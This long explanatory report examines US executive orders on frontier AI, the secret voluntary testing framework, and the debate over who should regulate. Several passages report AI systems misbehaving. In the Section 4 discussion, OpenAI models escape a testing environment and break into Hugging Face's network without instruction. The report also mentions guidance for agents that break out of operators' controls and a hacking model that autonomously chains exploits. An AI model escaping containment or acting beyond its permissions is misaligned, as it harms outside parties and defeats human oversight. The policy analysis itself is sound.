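# Executive Orders on Frontier AI: Whether They Can Constrain AI Developers, and the US Dispute over Who Should Regulate

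## What an executive order can do and how frontier AI became its subject

An executive order is a written instruction from the president of the United States to the federal government. Since 2023, Joe Biden and Donald Trump have used executive orders and related voluntary agreements to influence the companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Biden's October 2023 order required some of those companies to report safety tests. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office, and promised to keep government out of the industry's way. In June 2026 he signed an order under which developers can choose to show the government their strongest models before release. Observers disagree about whether these orders and agreements constrain a company that would rather not cooperate. They also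 disagree about who should write the rules, since Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI and some states have passed their own.

### What an executive order is

The Constitution never mentions executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but presidents have used them since George Washington. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, begins with Washington's request that the heads of his departments give him "a clear account" of their affairs. The most widely accepted description of executive orders, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2010), comes from a House committee in 1957. It defines them as directives or actions by the president, which may have the force of law when they rest on authority from the Constitution or a statute.

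Most of the argument over AI orders is about whether the president has the legal power to put duties on private companies. The president can tell executive branch officials what to do, but to bind a private company he generally needs a statute in which Congress grants that power. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply for national defence, to make companies training the largest models share certain safety results (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Trump's June 2026 order names no such statute and directs its instructions to cabinet secretaries and agency heads.

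A president can issue an order quickly. Under a procedure that John F. Kennedy laid down in 1962, a draft goes to the president's budget office, then to the attorney general for legal review, then to the Federal Register (the government's official gazette) and back to the president. Presidents have skipped steps, and Richards finds no legal penalty for doing so. Nobody has to consult the public. The Supreme Court has held that people cannot challenge the president's own act under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, although they can sue the officials who carry out an order.

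| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Anyone Congress names, companies included | Congress repeals it, or a court strikes it down |
| Agency rule | An agency, using power from a statute, usually after public comment | People and companies within that statute's reach | The agency repeats the procedure, or a court or Congress overturns it |
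| Executive order | The president | Federal officials; companies only where a statute gives the president that power | Any later president revokes it; Congress can also cancel one that rests on a statute |
| Voluntary agreement | Companies and officials | Nobody in law, unless the parties write an enforceable contract | Either side walks away |

A president can still pressure companies and states without commanding them, because the government buys software, licenses exports and awards grants. In December 2025, Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband grant money from states whose AI laws conflict with federal policy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By June 2026, the Axios newsletter *AI+ Government* (2026) was describing export controls, voluntary testing and procurement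 guidelines as the parts of a "shadow AI policy" with few published standards.

An ordinary executive order directs federal agencies, as an order about vocabulary shows. On September 29, 2026, Trump told agencies, but not companies, to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites and reports. A week earlier he had complained to the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports. The order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. In federal documents written after the order, "super intelligence" therefore means AI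 of any sort. Elsewhere the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. She found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI".

### The companies and the federal bodies

Five developers come up most often. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, Meta makes Muse, and xAI makes Grok. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, so SpaceX's name appears on AI agreements. Microsoft also trains models, and Nvidia designs the chips that most developers depend on.

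On the government's side the work falls to several bodies:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons. It belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency.
- The NSA, the National Security Agency, gathers electronic intelligence for the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). Its director decides which models are good enough at hacking to fall under the June 2026 order.
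- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defends civilian federal networks and can issue binding directives to civilian agencies.
- BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the Commerce Department, runs export controls, the rules on what technology may reach foreign countries or foreign nationals.
- The White House, meaning the president's own staff, drafts the orders and coordinates the agencies. The national cyber director works there.

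CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration kept it but removed "safety" from the name. After the vocabulary order, the centre became CAISSI (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). Its agreements with developers have been voluntary throughout.

Which officials lead on AI has depended a good deal on personalities. Axios reported that Amazon took safety concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in June 2026, though he has no formal responsibility for AI testing, and that his role had become a source of friction with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. In the June order, Trump gave the Treasury the lead on a clearinghouse for software flaws. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank,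 questioned that choice because much of the government's cyber expertise sits in departments to which Trump gave only a consulting role.

### Four tests of a credible constraint

A rule credibly constrains a developer if the developer expects it to be lawful, checked, enforced and lasting, and plans accordingly. Any of these four expectations can fail separately.

An executive order first needs a basis in the Constitution or a statute. Without one, a company can refuse to comply and expect to win in court. An order whose legal basis is doubtful may still get results for a while, because suing the government takes time and damages goodwill, but a developer's lawyers will not treat its authority as settled.

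Officials must also be able to see what a developer is doing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. These give officials real insight into the industry, but only as far as the companies allow. Goldman quotes Gary McGraw, head of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a security nonprofit, whose group counted 23 security risks inside the "black box" that vendors manage themselves. Funding also limits what CAISI can see. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, but the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still judged it underfunded compared with its foreign counterparts. The public sees less than officials do. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the voluntary framework that the administration finalised in August 2026 doesn't require either side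 to publish results or even say that a review took place.

A company that refuses to follow an executive order might face a fine, lose a government contract or be unable to release its product. Trump attached no such penalty to the June 2026 order, and he wrote into it that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The guidance that followed in October is also voluntary. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for cases where AI agents break out of their operators' controls, and even notifying the government is optional. A developer may comply anyway for fear of something worse. Sources at the top AI companies told Axios in May that the labs wanted a partnership with the government to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). The effect of such a threat is hard to measure, and it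 disappears once companies stop believing in the threat.

The final test is how long an order lasts. A later president can generally revoke any earlier order, and Biden's lasted 448 days. A company planning how to build and release models over several years has to consider whether the next administration, or even the one that issued the rule, will drop it.

### Orders, agreements and events since 2023

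- July 21, 2023: Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the 2023 order.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes the 2023 order, and three days later signs a replacement meant to remove barriers to AI development.
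- December 11, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the state-law order, against state AI laws.
- April 7, 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and limits access to selected organisations.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June 2026 order.
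- Week of June 8, 2026: The Commerce Department puts export controls on Anthropic's newest models, a step that the Brennan Center (2026) describes as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5.
- Early August 2026: Officials finalise the voluntary framework for early access, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports, and keep its terms secret.
- September 29, 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight.
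- November 3, 2026: Voters elect a new Congress in the midterm elections.
- December 3, 2026: Officials and the six signatories agree on dates for carrying out the Accord, the first of them December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Why Mythos Preview moved the White House

Before April 2026, the administration had given little sign that it would issue the June order. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety". On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, aimed to give AI companies largely free rein. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eighteen days later.

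Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash a machine or take control of it. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. Finding such flaws used to take rare expertise, and many went unnoticed for years. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human steering. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that people choose for firewalls because of its reputation for security. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete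 control of the machine. Maintainers have since patched the flaws in all three examples.

The same skill helps both attackers and defenders, but a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix and get every hospital and water company to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. Anthropic therefore withheld the model from general release and gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

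Officials reacted within weeks. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large financial firms to an urgent meeting, CSIS notes. On a call with the chief executives of the biggest AI companies, Vance said he worried that small-town banks, hospitals and water plants might face attacks that local governments could not handle, according to the Wall Street Journal article *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026). The administration also asked Anthropic to hold off on widening access. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the company had wanted to go from roughly 50 organisations to 120.

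The administration disliked AI rules but acted on AI's hacking ability for three reasons that did not apply to other AI risks. The people in danger were identifiable, and many lived in small towns with no say in what a San Francisco company released. Anthropic's caution could not contain the problem because, Axios reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos by early May, and Chinese labs were racing to catch up. Cyberattacks are also a national-security matter, so officials could act on them without adopting the Biden administration's wider concerns about ethics and existential danger, a difference in framing that Goldman points out.

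Some people around Trump were not persuaded. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had shaped the hands-off policy, said on his podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat". He did not think it was one, provided everyone used the new tools to strengthen their defences. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said new models should go through a process and be proven safe "just like an FDA drug". Allies of the administration objected that drug-style approval would wreck its pro-growth policy.

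The objectors won much of the argument. Trump called off a signing planned for May 21, saying that he disliked parts of the text and feared it would get "in the way" of the American lead over China (CBS News, *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*). The period of early government access fell from 90 days in a leaked draft to 30 in the version he signed on June 2. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, considered the signed order a fundamental change of approach. CSIS thought the administration still had little appetite to regulate, and pointed out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to CAISI testing before release. CSIS's view better fits what the order requires of companies, because the developer still decides whether to show a model to the government early, even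 though more agencies may now see it.

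## What the federal orders on frontier AI say

Biden's 2023 order required developers to give the government information about their models. Trump's June 2026 order created a voluntary way for developers to hand over the models themselves. Officials can learn more from testing a model than from reading its developer's report, so they could learn more under Trump's order than they did under Biden's, but only about companies that agree to take part.

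### The 2023 order: reports on training, tests and computers

Biden aimed his reporting rules at "dual-use foundation models". His order, as printed in the Federal Register, defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and worked across a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards meant to keep users from its dangerous abilities.

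Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports, under the Defense Production Act. Any company that was developing such a model, or showed an intent to, had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the finished parameters, which anyone with enough computing power can run), and how the company guarded them
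- the results of its red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what it had done to meet safety objectives

NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for the tests. Until the guidelines were ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Biden's order did not require them to run such tests during this period, so a company that had run none had no results to report.

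The order's definition of a dangerous model is hard to apply before the model exists, so Biden also set numerical thresholds for reporting, which Commerce could later replace. A company had to report a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, communicated at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

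A cluster that just met the definition, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so training would take longer. A developer could work out on its own, before buying the chips, whether it would have to report.

Foreign developers can train models on computing power rented from US cloud companies. Biden therefore also gave Commerce 90 days to propose regulations requiring those companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Until Commerce set its own test, a model met this description if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of the size described above. The regulations would also have required cloud companies to cut off foreign resellers that refused to pass on the same information.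 Biden told Commerce only to propose these rules, so cloud companies did not have to comply until the department had finished the regulation.

The reporting section stated no penalty and gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release. A company could have reported alarming test results and released the model the next day. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, identifies only two main categories of rules on AI and cloud companies in the whole order. But Biden also asked the Homeland Security secretary to recommend, within 180 days, ways to regulate or oversee models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

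### What replaced it in January 2025

After revoking the 2023 order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on January 23, 2025. The order made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and put no new duties on developers. It told officials to review agency actions taken under the 2023 order and undo any that conflicted with that aim, and it gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Trump released the plan that July. It called for removing "onerous regulations", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. For the next sixteen months, the government relied on CAISI's voluntary agreements for an early look at frontier models.

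### The June 2026 order, clause by clause

Trump opened the June order by crediting American leadership in AI to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Section 2 gave the officials in charge of national security and military systems 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of those systems. CISA also had 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian agencies. It also had to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

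The clearinghouse in Section 2(d) brings the Treasury, the NSA and CISA together with companies that volunteer. It coordinates the search for software flaws so that teams don't duplicate each other's scanning, confirms reported flaws are real, decides which to fix first and gets the fixes distributed. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on July 14, twelve days after the order's deadline, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle was already taking in and ranking flaws and ran on existing powers and resources. The announcement does not include how many flaws have been found or fixed. Trump did not attach new money. He asked the budget office to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools that detect flaws, and told the federal personnel office to expand cybersecurity hiring.

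Section 3 concerns developers. Section 3(a) gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, but must consult other officials first. The threshold is based only on cyber ability, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although it could have met the definition in Biden's 2023 order. Developers could calculate whether a model was covered under that order, but they cannot do so now because the threshold is secret and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

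Section 3(b) is the voluntary framework. It offers developers three things:

- They can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
- They can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
- They can work with the government to choose trusted partners, the organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

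Section 3(b) does not entitle the NSA to examine an unreleased model if its developer never asks. The director could still judge a model after its release, when early access would no longer be useful.

In the text printed in the Federal Register, the period for government access to a model runs for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Public release comes after the partners' stage, for which the order sets no length. If the government used its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for two months, officials would have seen it three months before the public did. "Up to" also makes 30 days a ceiling, so a developer could offer a week. Reporters have often wrongly placed the 30 days before public release, as Fortune (2026) did on the day of the signing and Forlini (2026) did in August in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release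 AI model evaluation framework*. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reads the clause correctly, as The Washington Times (2026) had done with similar wording in the May draft.

Trump specified in Section 3(c) that the section does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House's summary of the order omits the words "in this section", which makes the promise sound broader than it is. The clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Center for American Progress calls the export controls that Commerce put on Anthropic's models ten days later a "stark contradiction" of the clause. The controls are in tension with the promise Trump appeared to make, but they come from a separate law, and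 3(c) does not cover them. Just Security points out that a licensing scheme based on the order alone would have lacked statutory authority anyway.

In Section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud when someone uses AI to break into a computer, or uses it during a break-in to commit another crime. The section mentions AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) but creates no new offence. It fits poorly with the incident that drew most attention that summer. In July, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal test and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to. The main federal computer-crime statute mostly punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, so prosecutors would probably struggle to use it against a developer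 in a case like that.

Section 5 contains the standard closing terms of an executive order. Officials must carry out the order within existing law and budgets, and it gives nobody a right they could enforce in court against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days, or gave a trusted partner access that the developer had opposed, the developer could not sue for breach of the order and would need some other ground, such as a signed agreement.

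### How 90 days became 30

Early ideas for the June order were tougher than the order itself. In the last week of April, the national cyber director's office met technology companies and trade groups to discuss a security framework for AI. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the plan would have required the Pentagon to test the safety of models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. The requirement would have covered only models used by government, not every release. Axios reported a day later that other officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them. Trump's eventual order is much closer to that proposal.

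It is unclear how far into May a mandatory version survived. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a draft the White House showed companies on May 19 called on them to submit certain models "at least 90 days before their release". The leaked draft, published in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, was voluntary. It has "up to 90 days" before release to trusted partners, and it contains the ban on licensing in the same words as the signed order. Companies may have seen an earlier and harsher text, or someone may have paraphrased loosely.

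Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, in front of technology executives. That morning and the evening before, he spoke with David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One source said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something wanted by "doomers", a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Sacks reportedly told Trump that the companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary process might one day become compulsory. Gizmodo relayed another explanation from Politico for why the signing did not go ahead, which was that the top chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. Both the industry and the right were divided over the order. OpenAI reportedly supported it, and Steve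 Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged the president to sign.

Trump signed the order in private twelve days later. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared it with the draft and found two notable differences. The signed order cut early access to 30 days, though some in industry had pushed for 14, and it added the commerce secretary to the officials to consult, where the draft had named only the head of NIST. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks "won the battle" over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document.

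The two texts support Cooksey's reading. Sacks's fear that a voluntary system would become mandatory applies equally to the signed version, which shortens the period but leaves the rest of the voluntary framework's wording unchanged. The shorter period matters most to developers that do not feel free to refuse, because others could have ignored either deadline.

### The unpublished framework

Trump's officials had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework with the developers. A White House official said on August 3 that they had met the deadline, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials presented the framework to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with some smaller firms. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that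 officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that attended have had to work largely from memory.

Trump's order classified the hacking benchmark and its threshold, but not the framework. The official said the government need not "broadcast" a document to everyone merely because it is unclassified. Officials also told the companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress found the same on October 13 in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

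What the public knows about the framework comes mostly from people who attended the August 4 briefing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, cites attendees who said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A closed-source model is one whose developer keeps the weights to itself and sells access. This definition is broader than the order's in that a national security risk could be a biological weapon as well as a cyberattack. It is narrower in that the order does not distinguish closed models from open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, and one source summed up the government's approach as telling companies "you know what I mean". It is also not known how this test fits with the NSA director's classified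 threshold.

The sources also said that models under review would sit in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who opened them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. If developers do that, the trusted partners' stage will have to be short, and the gap between the order's actual timetable and the misreported one will shrink. Officials would also be testing nearly the finished product, but there would be less time to fix any problems they found.

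The decision to leave out open models may matter more than any of these procedures. A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a review before release is the best chance to catch a dangerous ability. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American process would not have reached their makers anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was always the wrong tool for Chinese model families such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. He expects the government to deal with them through separate rules on access and procurement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution concluded from the exclusion that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Hoefer's argument does not apply to American open models, which are also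 left out of the process.

The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release, such as the one at Hugging Face. Congress has passed no law on such reports. The European Union requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

It was also unclear at the briefing which organisations could become trusted partners and whether foreign governments might be among them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments, which someone in industry had already asked about the May draft. The answer affects allies that want to run their own safety tests.

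Five Democratic senators had sent the administration a letter with nine questions on August 3 and requested answers within 30 days (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked what standards officials use to decide that a model is too dangerous, what legal powers they rely on, how a company can contest a decision, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. The reports from the briefing partly answer one of the nine questions, about who conducts reviews.

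Twenty-eight groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that officials may need to withhold some parts for security, but argue that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies against smaller and open-source rivals. More immediately, secrecy weakens the framework as a voluntary scheme. Semafor found that companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer, because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to.

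Trump has added little to these terms since. Neither the vocabulary order of September 29 nor a second order he signed that day, about a government website, changes them, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

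| | 2023 order (revoked) | June 2026 order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data; clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| Duty | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results; report large clusters; cloud companies to report foreign customers once Commerce issued a rule | None; developers may offer up to 30 days' access before release to trusted partners |
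| Agency | Commerce Department, with NIST writing the test guidelines | NSA director designates models; Treasury, NSA and CISA lead on the framework |
| Risk covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks; the framework reportedly extends to other national security risks |
| Penalty | None stated in the reporting section | None |

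## The case that the orders are a reasonable minimum

Trump's June 2026 order imposes no requirements on developers, but people who otherwise disagree about AI welcomed it. Most of them think officials need to examine the most dangerous models before release, and that a president can arrange this sooner than Congress can, even if only for companies that agree to it. They disagree about whether the government should do more.

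### Who makes the case

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, supports the idea behind both orders, collaborative testing before release. In his office's *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026), he praised the idea and said he had also done so when Biden's order first advanced it. But he complained that Trump was redoing something Trump himself had "hastily dismantled" in his first year. Warner wanted a voluntary scheme run by the NSA before Trump did. His committee put one in its intelligence bill three years in a row, and Trump's allies rejected it in 2024 and 2025.

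Several security analysts approved of the June order because it gives officials early access to models. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan said this access gives national security agencies visibility "they have long lacked". Kit Conklin, in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026), compared the government's need to balance competitiveness and security to the Federal Reserve's pursuit of two goals at once. He thought the order struck the right balance, "at least for now", and much preferred it to licensing. The conservative America First Policy Institute also liked the order's voluntary design. Mahmood (2026), in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, commended Trump for letting security agencies test models in a "timely manner". Anthropic and OpenAI each called the order an important step,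 according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, although OpenAI also wanted compulsory testing.

Others praised the order mainly as a beginning. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, welcomed it in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) and asked for a mandatory review that could block a release.

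Populist conservatives played a part in the order's history, but their support for it was qualified. Ward (2026) welcomed it in *Trump's AI executive order strikes the right balance between innovation and security*, an opinion piece for the conservative outlet Human Events. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said he was pleased that Trump was taking the risks seriously, but his group asked Congress to make the reviews compulsory, California Insider reported. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for more than Trump later signed. Their letter urged the White House to mandate reviews of the most powerful models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). In September, Bannon called for immediate executive action while Congress works on a longer-term law,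 according to NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026). He therefore supports using orders as a stopgap, though he may not be satisfied with this one.

### Why act by order, and why ask only for access

The case for the orders starts from urgency. *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, argues that opponents of regulation had assumed models would never become powerful enough to threaten national security, and that Mythos Preview showed they were wrong. That slightly oversimplifies the opposition, since David Sacks recognised that Mythos could hack and still thought widespread defensive use would be enough. But even his approach requires defenders to get the tools before attackers do. Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council pointed out that Washington took roughly two months after the Mythos announcement to settle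 on a coordinated response.

Congress would have taken longer to act than the White House did. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. Hawley supported the June order's aims but said "I would go farther" (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). In mid-September the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

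However, Congress's slowness is partly the president's doing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's continued opposition to regulation, and his allies rebuffed Warner's proposal for voluntary testing. A president who discourages legislation can't fairly treat its absence as outside his control. Still, no statute was close in June, so officials who wanted to examine the next model like Mythos that summer had to rely on an order or on CAISI's existing agreements. Demands for a law also continued after the order. Transformer noted that Senator Ted Cruz, who had long dismissed AI risks, was urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk" once Trump had signed.

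*Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* contains separate assessments by Ferren and Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen's central point was that the government "cannot assess what it cannot see", and only the labs can see a new model's abilities. He thought both sides would learn from working together. Developers know the technology but lack the experience to judge which threats a foreign government or criminal gang could carry out, while security officials have that experience but often can't tell a new danger from a familiar one. Officials also need practice because they have long experience of testing weapons and network equipment, but much less of testing systems that give different answers to the same question and change with every update.

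Early access to a model gives the government time to strengthen its own networks and those of banks and hospitals, and could also help it carry out cyberattacks. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council expected the NSA to gain a significant intelligence advantage from measuring how well unreleased models can hack, and expected that knowledge to shape both offensive and defensive doctrine. Some supporters of the order would count this as a benefit. But Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, warned in its *Noteworthy* (2026) that putting an intelligence agency in charge might send the wrong message to allies who are considering American technology.

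Supporters also say that early access puts little burden on developers. The larger labs already test their models for hacking ability, and a month with the government can overlap with their own final checks. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House science policy adviser now at the Atlantic Council, thought a standard process could even save developers work, because Anthropic had to invent its own arrangements for releasing Mythos Preview. Gabrielle Tran of IST argued that if only one lab submits to scrutiny, it may lose time while its rivals release their models, but if all the leading labs submit, none falls behind.

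The benefit Tran describes depends on rivals also joining, which a voluntary framework cannot guarantee. DeBlanc-Knowles herself found it easy to imagine a developer rushing a model to market instead of waiting for federal officials. Matthew Ferren, the other Council on Foreign Relations contributor, expected American frontier labs to take part, if only to head off more invasive regulation later. If he is right, developers see early access as a small burden partly because they compare it with stricter regulation.

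### A benchmark that a mandatory system could use

The most ambitious claim for the June order is that it prepares the ground for rules that Trump says he doesn't want. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Just Security, 2026), by an analyst at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order supplies the "scaffolding" for a workable mandatory regime in the form of a classified benchmark, which lets the government measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

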